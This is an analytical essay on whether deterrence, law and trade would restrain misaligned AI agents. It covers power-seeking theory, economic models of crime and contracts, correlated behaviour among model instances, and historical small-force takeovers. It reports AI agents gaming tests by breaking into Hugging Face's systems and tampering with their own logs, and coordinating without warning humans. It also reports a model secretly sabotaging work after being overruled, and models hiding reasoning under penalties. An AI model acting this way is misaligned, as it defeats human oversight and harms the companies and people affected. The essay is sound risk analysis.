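V is the total reward an agent can get from that situation onwards if it acts as well as possible, and R is the reward for its current situation. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the agent gives to each step relative to the one before. The average is over the rewards the agent might have.

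In a simplified example, an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with two places where it can stay forever. The three final states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, but we don't know which has which. Shutdown has a power of 2, the average of the three rewards. The room has a power of about 2.67, because the agent can choose the better of its two places. The highest reward is in the room in four of the six possible arrangements, so a patient agent would usually avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

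Thorstad replies by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland has eight states and the room still has two, the highest reward is in Dreamland in 80% of the possible arrangements. By the same reasoning, most agents should choose to count sheep forever, and developers could make them safe by offering them Dreamland. If we object that a sensible agent would see little difference between the eight states, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do, including whether they'll avoid shutdown. Developers also don't choose goals by shuffling rewards at random, so a result about most possible goals is weak evidence about the agents they will train.

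The Hugging Face attack supports *goal pursuit* on a modest scale, since the agents sought access to the company's systems to get a passing score. But there is no sign that they wanted lasting control of them, so the attack isn't evidence for *catastrophic goal pursuit*.

### How human do safe motives have to be?

An AI might also be safe without having human motives. In a 2025 essay, written shortly before he joined Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that current training methods will give AI a messy set of strange drives, and that a superintelligence will therefore create a world with almost no value to humans.

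Carlsmith accepts that AI may well have strange motives, and that these would be disastrous in an AI that tries to reshape the whole future according to its own values. But such an AI would be dangerous with nearly any values, because even one with perfect values would have reason to take control. He thinks developers should instead aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses certain actions, such as resisting shutdown. It would refuse them the way an honest person refuses to lie. She won't lie now even to avoid telling five lies later, because she rejects the act of lying and isn't trying to minimise lies overall.

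He imagines one AI that values honesty and another that values "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behaviour in training. The two would disagree about some unusual cases, but that matters only if such a case comes up and the second AI then does something catastrophic. Image classifiers can similarly be fooled by slightly altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person, so they evidently don't see as people do, but they still recognise most new pictures of cats.

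This weakens the link between inhuman motives and disaster, which Byrnes's argument also relies on. However, Carlsmith concedes that refusals can fail when an AI is also trying hard to achieve a distant goal. An AI that refuses to lie may still mislead people without technically lying, or decide that an important enough goal justifies a lie. Absolute prohibitions would avoid that problem, but he thinks they would make the AI too cautious to be useful. Strange motives make these problems harder to manage, because people can't easily predict how the AI will apply them.

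Carlsmith's case is therefore more convincing for AI of intermediate ability, while people can still limit what it can do. He also complains that pessimists treat strange behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard but don't treat good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easy. When he wrote, the misbehaving models he knew of had mostly pursued goals that people could recognise, such as completing a task or avoiding replacement. The persona theory predicts this, but Byrnes would also expect it at this stage.

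### What should change as reinforcement learning grows

Developers are relying more on reinforcement learning, which should gradually make the two accounts easier to tell apart. Neither side has published a full list of predictions, but these seem to follow:

| Question | If learned personas still dominate | If the search for reward dominates |
|---|---|---|
| What happens when training rewards cheating? | The Assistant becomes a worse character in general, even where that earns nothing | The agent cheats and hides it wherever this pays, but has no reason for pointless malice |
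| Does it help to say in training that cheating is allowed? | Yes, most of the wider misbehaviour disappears | Not much, because cheating earns the same reward |
| What would make the AI safer? | Better examples, including stories about good AI | Rewards that make it care about people, which nobody yet knows how to design |

Models could also show both patterns at once. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant persona explains, and whether the underlying model could have goals of its own. They leave open whether the answer will change as models grow and training methods develop.

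When a commenter asked what evidence might change his mind, Byrnes described three possible results. He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, used only reinforcement learning, and still got an AI that wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model behaved well after so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning was no longer in any recognisable language. He might be confused if reinforcement learning produced results that the original pretrained model would practically never have reached, however many attempts it made. Using more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining wouldn't be enough, because the model could still depend mainly on what it had learned from human text.

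The experiments on emergent misalignment start with models that have learned from a huge amount of human writing, then add a small amount of bad training. They are good evidence that such models generalise by inferring a character, but they can't show whether that character would persist through training in which reward mattered far more than imitation.

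## Would punishment, law and trade restrain an AI as they restrain people?

Societies rely on deterrence as well as good character. Many people who would willingly cheat on their taxes pay them because the tax office might notice. If nobody can be sure what character an AI agent has acquired in training, or whether it will last, the obvious fallback is to treat the agent like a person we don't trust and give it more to lose than to gain by misbehaving.

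### The price of an offence

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker modelled crime as a choice like any other, in which people weigh what they might gain against the punishment they might get. A simple version leaves out attitudes to risk and adds a term for conscience. A person offends if:

G > pL + m

G is the gain from doing wrong compared with the best lawful alternative, p is the chance of getting caught, L is the loss if caught, and m is the internal penalty for doing wrong, such as guilt. *Deterrence* is the restraint that comes from pL, the expected loss from getting caught.

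Suppose a clerk with no conscience could steal $100. She has a 20% chance of getting caught, which would cost her $1,000 in fines and lost wages. Her expected loss is $200, so she leaves the money alone. Now suppose she has almost nothing to lose, or that she has a strong conscience but nobody is watching:

| Case | G | p | L | m | pL + m | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiff penalty, no conscience | 100 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 0 | 200 | She obeys |
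| Almost nothing to lose, no conscience | 100 | 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 2 | She steals |
| Nobody watching, strong conscience | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | She obeys |

In the second case, even certain detection wouldn't deter her, because she would gain $100 and lose only $10. The expected punishment is the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty, so deterrence disappears if either is close to zero. Conscience doesn't depend on either, so it still works when both are close to zero.

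### What an AI has to lose

A convicted person can lose money, freedom and reputation, but an AI agent has none of these unless somebody provides them. Lemieux and Abouzeid find nothing in the 2026 incidents that corresponds to classical deterrence, in which an offender holds back for fear of a penalty. The developers, their testing partners and the victims bore the consequences.

An agent pursuing a goal does have something to lose if it is stopped, but only what it could have achieved honestly. On the ExploitGym tasks that no model had solved, an agent that expected to fail had very little to lose by cheating. Prisons have a similar problem with inmates already serving life sentences.

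The Hugging Face agents expected a check, but they mostly kept cheating and tried to lower their chance of being caught. Kimi K3 cheated much less when Ozer and Nti's note warned of a human auditor, though the note may have worked by reminding it that someone cared about the rules rather than by making it expect a penalty.

Developers also penalise models during training, but this isn't punishment in Becker's sense. A speeding ticket gives the same driver a new reason to slow down, whereas training changes a model's weights when its output scores badly, which is more like altering the driver. This could be better than deterrence if it raised m, because the agent would then behave well without supervision. But it could also just teach the model to recognise when it is being monitored and behave well only then.

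### Barnett's case for law and compromise

Matthew Barnett, a critic of AI risk analogies, thinks incentives could restrain most misaligned agents as long as none has overwhelming power. He points out that people also want different things, but mostly trade and obey the law anyway. He cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that a conflict of interests isn't enough to explain why rational states go to war. Both sides lose lives and resources in a war, so there is usually a settlement they would both prefer. If they fight, something must have stopped them from reaching it.

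Barnett imagines an AI of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it robbed a factory, people might deactivate it, and then it couldn't get any more paperclips. If the law lets it own property and sell its work, it can buy paperclips instead. The right to own property would reduce G, because the AI would have a lawful way to get what it wants, and increase L, because it would have something to forfeit.

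Barnett extends the argument to AIs that are much more capable than people. Such an AI could get rich through honest work, and it would have little reason to rob people who pose no threat to it, just as a billionaire has little reason to steal from someone on the minimum wage. It would also want protection from other AIs. If the law let the strong take from the weak, an older AI could be the next victim when better models appeared. Barnett thinks societies respect the savings of the elderly partly for this reason.

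He allows that an AI that valued stealing for its own sake wouldn't be restrained by punishment, law or trade, and that one far stronger than everyone else combined might not be either. He expects AI abilities to grow gradually, so there would be a long period when compromise is worthwhile.

This is a good argument against assuming that different goals must lead to open war, but it applies less well to secret crimes. Byrnes replied with the example of an AI that would profit from a pandemic and could start one without anyone knowing. Fearon's reasoning suggests that the AI and its victims should find a deal that both prefer to the pandemic. But that deal would be extortion, since people would be paying the AI not to make them ill, and it could demand more the next day. An AI that expected to escape detection might also prefer not to expose itself by making a threat. Only a high enough p would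 stop it, and Barnett's argument doesn't show that p would be high enough.

### The choice between trading and stealing

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) models a much stronger AI, a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants something people produce, such as zinc for making paperclips. It can buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson then removes people's protections step by step.

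| Situation | What people can do | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| The government can still punish it | Punish theft | Trades, if punishing theft costs people less than tolerating it |
| It is too strong to punish but has rivals | Move to a rival's territory | Takes only part of the zinc, if it is patient enough |
| It has no rivals and nobody can leave | Nothing | Taxes people and leaves them enough to keep producing, if it is patient enough |
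| It has only one chance to steal | Produce just enough to live on | Pays in advance for more zinc if it is patient enough, and otherwise ignores them |

In the first situation, the AI works out whether people would actually punish it for stealing the zinc. If catching it would cost more than the zinc is worth, they won't, so it steals. Thompson accepts that people might sensibly tolerate some theft by an AI, as they already tolerate some crime.

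The second and third situations share a condition. The AI holds back if:

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

S is what the AI gets by taking everything now, s is what it can take in each year after that, and T is what it gets every year if it takes a moderate share. δ, which is between 0 and 1, measures the AI's patience as the weight it gives to next year compared with this year.

Suppose S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. If the AI holds back, it gets 60 less this year and 30 more in every later year. Holding back is worthwhile if δ is at least 60 ÷ 90, or about 0.67. The political economist Mancur Olson used similar reasoning in 1993 to explain why a dictator who expects to stay in power may treat people better than a passing bandit would.

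The last situation draws on a study of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. Bandits can't steal goods that don't exist yet, so villagers can make raids unprofitable by producing very little. A bandit who wants more has to pay in advance. If an AI in the bandit's position values trade at 50 and leaving people alone at 20, it will pay in advance as long as it gives later deliveries at least 40% of the weight it gives immediate ones.

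Thompson concludes that an AI will take everything only if it is impatient and people can neither punish it nor leave. He thinks a superintelligence would probably be patient, because a program with backups has no natural lifespan.

In the model, an AI can have a reason to leave people something even if it doesn't care about them. But the model's standard for avoiding catastrophe is low. Thompson applies the third situation to slavery and argues that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these made the enslaved people more productive. Most people would regard permanent enslavement by a machine as a catastrophe even if it provided all of these.

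The result also depends on the AI needing what people produce. Suppose it could clear people off the land and use its own machines to get 50 a year from it. Then s is 50 and T is still 40, so taking everything yields more this year and every later year. Greater patience no longer restrains the AI, because it gives the AI more reason to invest in replacing people.

Thompson replies by appealing to *comparative advantage*. Even if an AI is better than people at producing zinc, it may have more valuable uses for its computing power, so it gains by letting them produce it. This gives the AI a reason to use human labour that is already available, but not necessarily to give up the land, energy and food that people need. Similarly, a farmer gains by using horses to pull his plough instead of pulling it himself, but he won't keep them for the job if a tractor costs less than their feed.

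He briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example by polluting. He suggests that people could pay it to pollute less, but it is hard to see what they would pay with, since this AI has little use for anything they own.

### Assets that a court could seize

Thompson's AI has one set of interests and a long future. Current agents often exist for a single run, and many instances may work on the same job, so it isn't clear who would bear the loss in Becker's inequality. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an imaginary case, set in 2030, in which a man lets his AI assistant improve his slow home internet. The assistant creates 17 copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents involved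 no longer exist, and the rest insist that they followed his instructions.

A court could hold a human responsible for harm an AI agent causes, and often should. But Arbel and colleagues think this won't be enough when agents work for long periods with little supervision and make decisions that no human reviews. The law would then need to give the agents themselves a reason to behave, and penalizing the wrong agent won't deter the one that caused the harm.

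One proposal is a new legal entity called an *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, owned by identifiable humans but run by AIs. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. An AI would have to present a secure digital certificate to act for the A-corp, which would tie each official act to one entity. If the A-corp caused harm, a court could take its money, including what it needs to pay for computing power.

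Property is also supposed to settle where one agent ends and another begins. AIs need computing power to do anything, so the AIs in charge of an A-corp would be careful to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would waste their assets and go out of business. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents with consistent goals. These A-corps would then obey the law to protect their assets, even if none of the AIs inside cared about the law.

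Fines could deter a company run by an AI (an "A-corp"), much as they are meant to deter ordinary companies, but only up to the value of its assets. If an offence gains $100 and has a 20% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $500 to deter it. An A-corp that owns $300 can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is at most $60, which is less than the $100 gain. Lawyers call such a defendant *judgment-proof*. The law could require a large deposit or insurance, but no deposit would cover the worst harms that people fear from AI.

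Competition might also favour A-corps that break the law without getting caught. It would eliminate those that lose their assets in court, but the undetected lawbreakers would have more money than their honest rivals.

The biggest difficulty is that an AI might get resources elsewhere. The agents of 2026 used leaked credentials, other people's servers and free online services. An agent running on stolen computing power has no assets for a court to seize. Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough and discuss making A-corps compulsory. A requirement would help with AIs that do business openly, but an agent that has escaped its developer's control could ignore it.

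### The people who make rules work

Punishment and property both depend on somebody to enforce the rules. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes argues that institutions work mainly because nearly everyone has an instinct to want the approval of others, which he calls Approval Reward. This instinct also leads people to spend their own time and money punishing those who break norms.

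Byrnes imagines designing a society in which anyone might be a thief. The person who installs your burglar alarm might be planning to rob you, and the people who vouch for the alarm company might be its accomplices. The same doubts apply to whoever counts the votes, guards the weapons or collects the taxes. Byrnes thinks no society has ever had rules that could work under these conditions. He adds that organisations run by computer code on blockchains, which try to manage without trust, have achieved little outside their own systems in about a decade.

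He also points to attempts at nation-building. A good constitution doesn't make a deeply corrupt country as well run as Switzerland, because people's expectations of one another also have to change. He guesses that about 99% of people in a well-run country want to follow and enforce norms, though his argument depends only on a large majority wanting to. Those people can usually contain the rest.

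In the inequality, p depends on other people's m. Suppose a colleague would notice the clerk's theft 40% of the time and report it half of those times, which gives the 20% chance of getting caught that kept her honest. If her colleagues reported thefts only when it profited them, they might report one in 20 of those they noticed. Then p would be 2%, her expected loss would be $20, and she would steal, although the law hadn't changed. She could also offer them a share of the money to keep quiet.

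The ACFE's fraud figures fit this account, since firms rely heavily on tips from employees to detect fraud, and employees often have little to gain by reporting a colleague. But some tipsters may have wanted revenge or a reward, so the figures don't show that conscience prompted most of the tips.

Barnett disagrees about why people behave well. He thinks they rarely plan elaborate deceptions because such plans usually fail. In his view, norms such as respect for property developed by trial and error because they helped people cooperate, so AIs that face similar problems should adopt similar norms. When cheating works, people quickly start doing it, as students did once ChatGPT could write their essays.

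The example supports Barnett's view that conscience is weaker than we like to think. But it also supports Byrnes, because schools will respond with supervised exams only if teachers care more about honesty than the cheats do.

How worrying this is depends on who enforces the rules. A few misaligned agents surrounded by honest officials are in much the same position as human criminals, and incentives should work on them fairly well if they have something to lose. Byrnes's argument applies fully once AIs that care nothing for norms do much of the policing, auditing and judging. He expects future AIs to lack any concern for norms by default, but says that if developers found a way to make nearly all of them want to follow and enforce norms, the comparison to a society of thieves would be misleading.

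### Outgrowing the balance of power

An agent that obeys the law only because it expects to lose by breaking it will stop obeying once it expects to gain. Suppose an AI agent with no conscience takes over the clerk's job and gradually gets better at hiding what it does. When p, its chance of being caught, falls from 20% to 5%, its expected loss falls from $200 to $50, and the $100 becomes worth stealing. Stealing also becomes worthwhile if p stays at 20% but the agent gains access to accounts holding $1,000. Its values haven't changed in either case. Its years of honest service were never evidence of a conscience, and an employer who thought they were would be giving it more access just as stealing became worthwhile.

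Barnett's critics make this point on a larger scale. A misaligned AI could obey the law while it gathered money and trust, then break the law once nobody could enforce it. Barnett answers that it would still face other powerful AIs, and that AIs have no natural reason to unite against people. Thompson's second situation also relies on rivalry between AIs, and he concedes that people lose their escape route if the AIs collude. The Hugging Face attack suggests that AIs might do so, because hundreds of instances cooperated although OpenAI had meant each to work alone.

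Humans could still have some protection if they kept a large share of the world's property and the AIs valued secure property rights. But that protection would depend on the AIs continuing to find property rights useful, and people would have less and less influence over that.

Researchers can test whether an agent is obeying out of fear by changing how likely it thinks it is to get caught. The evidence is mixed. A promise of privacy made Mythos 5 more candid, which suggests that it responds to who is watching. But Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only in simulations they had correctly identified as fake. Fear of detection doesn't explain this well, because an agent should especially expect researchers to be watching during a test. The models may have cared whether there were real victims, or they may have assumed that harm was allowed in a simulation.

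### Gaps in the contract

Even perfect enforcement requires a rule to enforce. In economics, *principal-agent theory* studies how someone who delegates work (the *principal*) should reward whoever does it (the *agent*) when the agent has different interests and its actions are partly hidden. The ideal solution is a complete contract, which would specify what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation.

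Nobody can write a contract that covers every contingency. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, for example, doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that the reward used to train an AI is incomplete for much the same reasons. Designers can't think of everything, adding detail takes effort, and they can't measure some of what they want. Misspecified rewards are therefore routine, and better engineering won't eliminate them.

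"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" compares a robot with a human worker. Each gets a reward for every box moved across a room, and a vase is in the way. The robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't account for vases. The worker's contract doesn't mention vases either, but she walks around the vase because she knows she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. Law and custom fill the gap in her contract, and she can work out roughly what they require.

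Principal-agent theory predicts that when only some parts of a job are measurable, strongly rewarding those parts draws effort away from the rest. Paying teachers by test scores encourages them to teach to the test, and paying mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to recommend unnecessary repairs. Coding agents that cheat to pass tests fit this prediction well. The theory also suggests weakening the reward for the measurable parts, even though that reduces effort on them.

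Another idea from economics is that an agent might reveal its motives by how willingly it asks for help. A misaligned AI has more to lose from being overruled than an aligned one, so frequent requests for human input could be a sign of alignment. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a strategic AI could ask only when it expected people to agree with it.

Principal-agent theory doesn't predict what an AI will want. It normally takes a worker's interests as given, such as higher pay and less effort, and predicts how she will respond to a contract. Developers choose an AI's reward, and a conflict of interests arises when that reward differs from what people really want, but the theory doesn't predict what goals training will then produce. Lemieux and Abouzeid accept the idea of incomplete contracts but not the full theory, because it would require them to assume that the agents have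 preferences of their own.

Standard models also assume that someone can enforce the contract, so we can't use them to predict how much harm an agent would do if it could disable the enforcement. Economists' experience with ordinary employees is therefore weak evidence about whether that harm would be small or disastrous.

Gaps in a contract matter most when an agent's instructions conflict with other people's interests. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe several simulated cases. GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide a $35,000 transfer from investors in some runs and warned the investors in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment on another model, and when the researchers overruled it, it secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't report a safety concern itself, so it gave an employee the evidence to do so. No contract covered these situations, and the models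 didn't fill the gaps consistently. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish guidance telling their models to raise concerns or decline a task before taking drastic action on their own.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that outside penalties such as damages and lost business would be difficult to apply to AI. They are more hopeful about something like guilt. Adam Smith wrote in 1759 that people judge their own conduct as if through the eyes of an "impartial spectator". An AI could similarly predict whether a community would condemn an action and count that against the action. The prediction would be about how people would judge the act if they knew about it, so it would still restrain the AI when nobody was looking.

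That judgement would sometimes be hard to predict. The vase might be sacred, or the boxes might contain medical equipment that patients urgently need. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI to learn how communities reach such judgements, because no fixed list of values would cover every case. But an AI, like a sociopath, could predict people's disapproval perfectly and still not care about it.

### Penalties that change the method

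Developers would have to train the AI to care, and the obvious way is to penalise signs of bad intent. Experiments suggest that penalising visibly bad reasoning can teach a model to hide it while it continues to misbehave.

Lemieux and Abouzeid compare this to *restrictive deterrence*, in which offenders respond to punishment by changing how they offend. They cite a 1996 study of crack dealers who learned to identify undercover police. The dealers stayed in business but became harder to catch, so anyone going by the number of arrests could have thought the problem was shrinking.

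The comparison is useful as a warning, but the causes may be quite different. A dealer knows about the police and plans around them. Training makes behavior that avoids the penalty more likely, which can produce concealment even if the model never intended it. Lemieux and Abouzeid don't claim the two share a mechanism.

In 2024, the legal scholars Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor proposed responding to harm by autonomous AI with measures similar to deterrence. If the only available penalty is a lower score in training, it may teach the AI to evade detection. Developers can reduce this risk by not penalising the signals they use for monitoring. For example, a developer who sees a model planning to cheat has to resist training it not to write such plans.

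The developer can also respond by fixing the task or the scoring system, or by rewarding honesty more. OpenAI now rewards agents for stopping safely, which gives an agent that can't get its data legitimately a better option than looking for leaked passwords. In Becker's terms, this lowers G and leaves L unchanged, so the agent has no new penalty to evade. Some agents may learn to give up too early, but that does much less harm than a break-in.

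## Could one AI system do more harm than one dangerous person?

Law and conscience don't have to stop everyone, because a person who ignores both can usually do only limited damage. A murderer has one body and has to sleep. A thief robbing a bank vault may need a driver and an alarm expert, and either might reveal the plan. These limits are so familiar that people rarely think of them as safety measures. If an AI system escapes some of them, it could do much more harm than an ordinary criminal whose motives are just as bad.

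The answer depends partly on what we count as one system. A single instance is fairly comparable to one person at a computer. But a model can run as thousands of instances at once, and if training has made the model misaligned, it should be compared to thousands of people with the same character.

### Bodies, hours and skills

Police can stop a burglar by arresting him, because he can only be in one place at a time. Software can run in many places at once, but it needs computing power in each of them. A model that tried to spread by itself would also have to obtain its own weights, which developers guard. OpenAI launched the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so the attack isn't an example of a model copying itself.

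OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes another way the agents extended their reach. One agent installed a small program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. Human hackers control other people's machines in much the same way, so this kind of reach comes from software in general. An AI system needs people or machines to hurt anyone physically, which limits its capacity for violence far more than its capacity for fraud or hacking.

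Working time is a bigger difference. If 700 agents each worked nonstop for a day, they would put in 16,800 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work for one person. A corporation can also put thousands of people to work, but it has to recruit them one by one. The agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. A skilled human team might have managed that too, but nobody has run the comparison.

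However, many of those hours were wasted. The agent that handed out the most assignments reported that too many others were duplicating work. Speed also helps less when the next step depends on a person. On July 10, agents requested access to private datasets. A few got it, but others never received a reply. Hugging Face's systems rejected some agents as bots.

A burglar who can't open a safe has to find someone who can or learn how, which usually takes practice even with another criminal's written instructions. Every instance of a model starts with the same broad set of skills, but whatever it works out during a run is normally lost when the run ends, because its weights haven't changed. At Hugging Face, the message board let agents pass on what they had learned. The agent that started the board gave a file of its findings to a newer instance, which had the same task and a much larger budget.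 On July 9 another agent posted a way to insert false text into the record of its commands, and by the end of that day at least 30 agents had tampered with their own records. Ten days later, instances of a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's software store, and used them to regain administrator access to it.

Copying a model doesn't give it skills it lacks, and the copies share its mistakes. The agents on the board spent days trying to get past a check that didn't exist. A more varied group might have included someone who doubted the check existed and submitted the answer. Wijk and colleagues think the agents achieved several things together that none could have managed alone, even with a long run, but they find it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

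### The accomplice problem

Anyone who needs accomplices has to tell them the plan, and each of them might refuse or report it. An AI system can instead use more instances of itself, which tend to make the same choice because they share the same dispositions. This tendency is called *correlated behaviour*.

Suppose a plot needs five colleagues, each of whom has a 1% chance of joining. If they decide independently, the chance that all five join is 1 in 10 billion. Now suppose the plot needs five instances of one model, and there is a 1% chance that training has given the model a disposition to join. Whatever leads one instance to join will lead the others to join too, so the chance that all five do is close to 1%. That is about 100 million times higher, even though each instance is no more likely to join than each colleague.

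The example flatters people somewhat. Real plotters approach friends who they expect will agree, so their accomplices' decisions aren't independent either.

It also exaggerates how alike the instances are. Instances with the same weights can make different decisions because they read different things during their runs and there is some randomness in what they write. Over 90% of the established agents on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, but not all of them did. One agent concluded that another was uploading malicious datasets and decided to keep away.

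Agents that took part in the cheating also differed in how much they would risk for the group. The agent that thought of using scripts to report on the scorer deleted its own script minutes before submitting its answer, because it thought the script might make it fail. Another agent promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly ruin its task, then tried to put it off for two hours. It apparently went ahead after a third agent urged it to keep its promise.

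A better calculation therefore has two steps. Let d be the chance that training has produced the bad disposition, and j the chance that an instance joins if it has that disposition. For n instances:

Chance that all join = d × jⁿ

If d is 1% and j is 90%, the results are:

| Number of agents | Independent, 1% each | Perfectly correlated | Partly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1% | 0.6% |
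| 20 | Practically zero | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 1% | About 1 in 4 million |

The last column shows that when a plot involves 100 instances, at least one will almost always refuse, but few plots need all of them. If the disposition is present, at least 80 of the 100 will join more than 99% of the time, and the plot can usually go ahead without the rest. An agent that refuses protects outsiders only if it also warns someone or obstructs the plot.

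None of the agents in the Hugging Face attack warned a human. If each of the 700 participants had even a 1% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would stay silent was 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 0.1%. So the agents were either very unlikely to warn anyone or shared the same reluctance. Some thought they had no way to reach a human, although they didn't look for one. Others raised their worries on the message board they shared with the other participants. One agent saw a private key in some logs and posted a call for urgent containment there. Developers could give agents an easy way to contact a person and test whether more of them then report a plot. This could make a large group of agents much riskier for a plotter to use, even if most of them would still join.

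The 90% figure is a poor guide to how other instances would behave. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never used the board, and the figure comes from agents that had already spent hours there among others discussing how to cheat. Instances that had solvable tasks, or that hadn't spent time among such agents, might have joined much less often.

Contact between agents probably mattered, as well as their shared weights. OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" as one of the four patterns of misalignment behind the incident. It had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI keeps agents apart in most of its training and testing, but lets them delegate work to one another in a fraction of cases. A model that has learned to cooperate with other agents may keep cooperating when they are breaking into a company.

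Even so, sharing weights didn't make the agents trust each other completely. One put a risky proposal to the board and allowed about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. Another accidentally impersonated a fellow agent and triggered an action nobody had approved. Gangs also have trouble knowing whose orders are genuine, but they seldom find a remedy within hours, as these agents did when they began adding cryptographic signatures to important messages. At least one agent still acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

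### A small minority of violent people

Criminal justice also relies on the fact that very few people commit most of the violence. *The 1 % of the population accountable for 63 %* (Falk, Wallinius and colleagues, 2013) counted convictions for violent crime from 1973 to 2004 among 2.39 million people born in Sweden between 1958 and 1980.

| Violent convictions per person | Share of the population | Share of all violent convictions |
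|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 0% |
| 1 or 2 | 2.9% | 36.8% |
| 3 to 10 | 0.9% | 43.4% |
| 11 or more | 0.1% | 19.8% |

About 1% of the population had three or more convictions, and that group accounted for 63% of the total. One person had 80. But convictions aren't the same as crimes. Police may find it easier to catch people they already know, which would make violence look more concentrated than it is. Falk and colleagues also left out sexual offences, which may have different causes, and first-generation immigrants, whose records were incomplete.

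Still, the pattern is strong enough to matter for policy, because a country can prevent a good deal of violence by dealing with a small number of people. Anyone who hires a stranger can also be fairly confident that he isn't one of them.

A firm that employs 1,000 people, each with a 1% chance of being a serious offender, will nearly always have roughly ten offenders. A firm that runs 1,000 instances of one model, which has a 1% chance of being seriously misaligned, would also have ten misaligned instances on average, but it has a 99% chance of having none and a 1% chance of having 1,000.

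Most firms of the second kind will never have trouble, so they may reasonably think their safeguards are working. The first firm gets regular practice at catching offenders, and its honest employees outnumber the offenders by about 99 to one. If each offender does a fixed amount of damage, the two firms face the same average loss. The second firm faces a larger average loss if some kinds of harm need hundreds of participants, or if its security staff can cope with ten offenders but not 1,000.

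Real models fall between these extremes. In AISI's tests, bad behaviour was concentrated in one or two models, much as violence is concentrated in a few people. But a single Mythos 5 agent was responsible for most of it, so instances of the same model can also differ greatly.

The nearest AI equivalent of locking up the violent 1% would be to withdraw the worst models. But somebody has to identify those models first, and withdrawal fails if copies of their weights are already running on computers the developer doesn't control.

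### Small forces that took over large societies

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three cases from the early 16th century in which a small European force defeated much larger powers. Kokotajlo uses them to answer the many people who find it reassuring that no single agent is stronger than everyone else put together.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace, fled the capital in 1520 after its people rebelled, and conquered it the following year. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized its emperor, and later ruled through puppets. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, set out to capture strategic ports around the Indian Ocean and had largely done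 so by 1513. In several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo, who writes about the future of AI and says he is no historian, thinks better technology only partly explains the Europeans' success. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment would have conquered Mexico. The Europeans had also learned from earlier conquests, so they were better at judging when to make an alliance and when they could get away with breaking one. He infers that an AI wouldn't need godlike technology to take over. Being somewhat better than its opponents at strategy and diplomacy might be enough.

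One objection is that the invaders did only a small part of the fighting. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Many of these allies had their own reason to fight, because they resented Aztec rule. Another objection is that disease explains much of the invaders' success. Smallpox killed many people on every side in Mexico, and the Incas were already suffering from a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived.

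Barnett, among others, raised the point about disease. In response, Kokotajlo limited his claim to times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew the limit after reading three long history books. Albuquerque's campaign partly supports him, because neither plague nor civil war contributed to it. However, Albuquerque wanted ports rather than whole empires, had more help from home than the other two, and still depended on local allies.

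The point about allies is therefore stronger than the point about disease, but it isn't very comforting. It suggests that an AI system would need human accomplices, and they could refuse. The software maintainer did so when a Mythos 5 agent pressed him to accept malicious code. But accomplices don't have to share a conqueror's aims. Cortés's allies wanted to be rid of the Aztecs, and the Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region. Kokotajlo imagines a war between two groups of people in which the side with AI advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are in charge.

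Other groups have seized power by different routes. In October 1917 the Bolsheviks took over the telephone exchanges, bridges and railway stations of Petrograd while their rivals were too divided to respond. In 1644 a Chinese general let a Manchu army through the Great Wall to help him fight the rebels who had captured Beijing, and the Manchus stayed and founded a dynasty. A capable AI system could take control of the services that people need to organise a response, or be invited in during an emergency and become impossible to remove.

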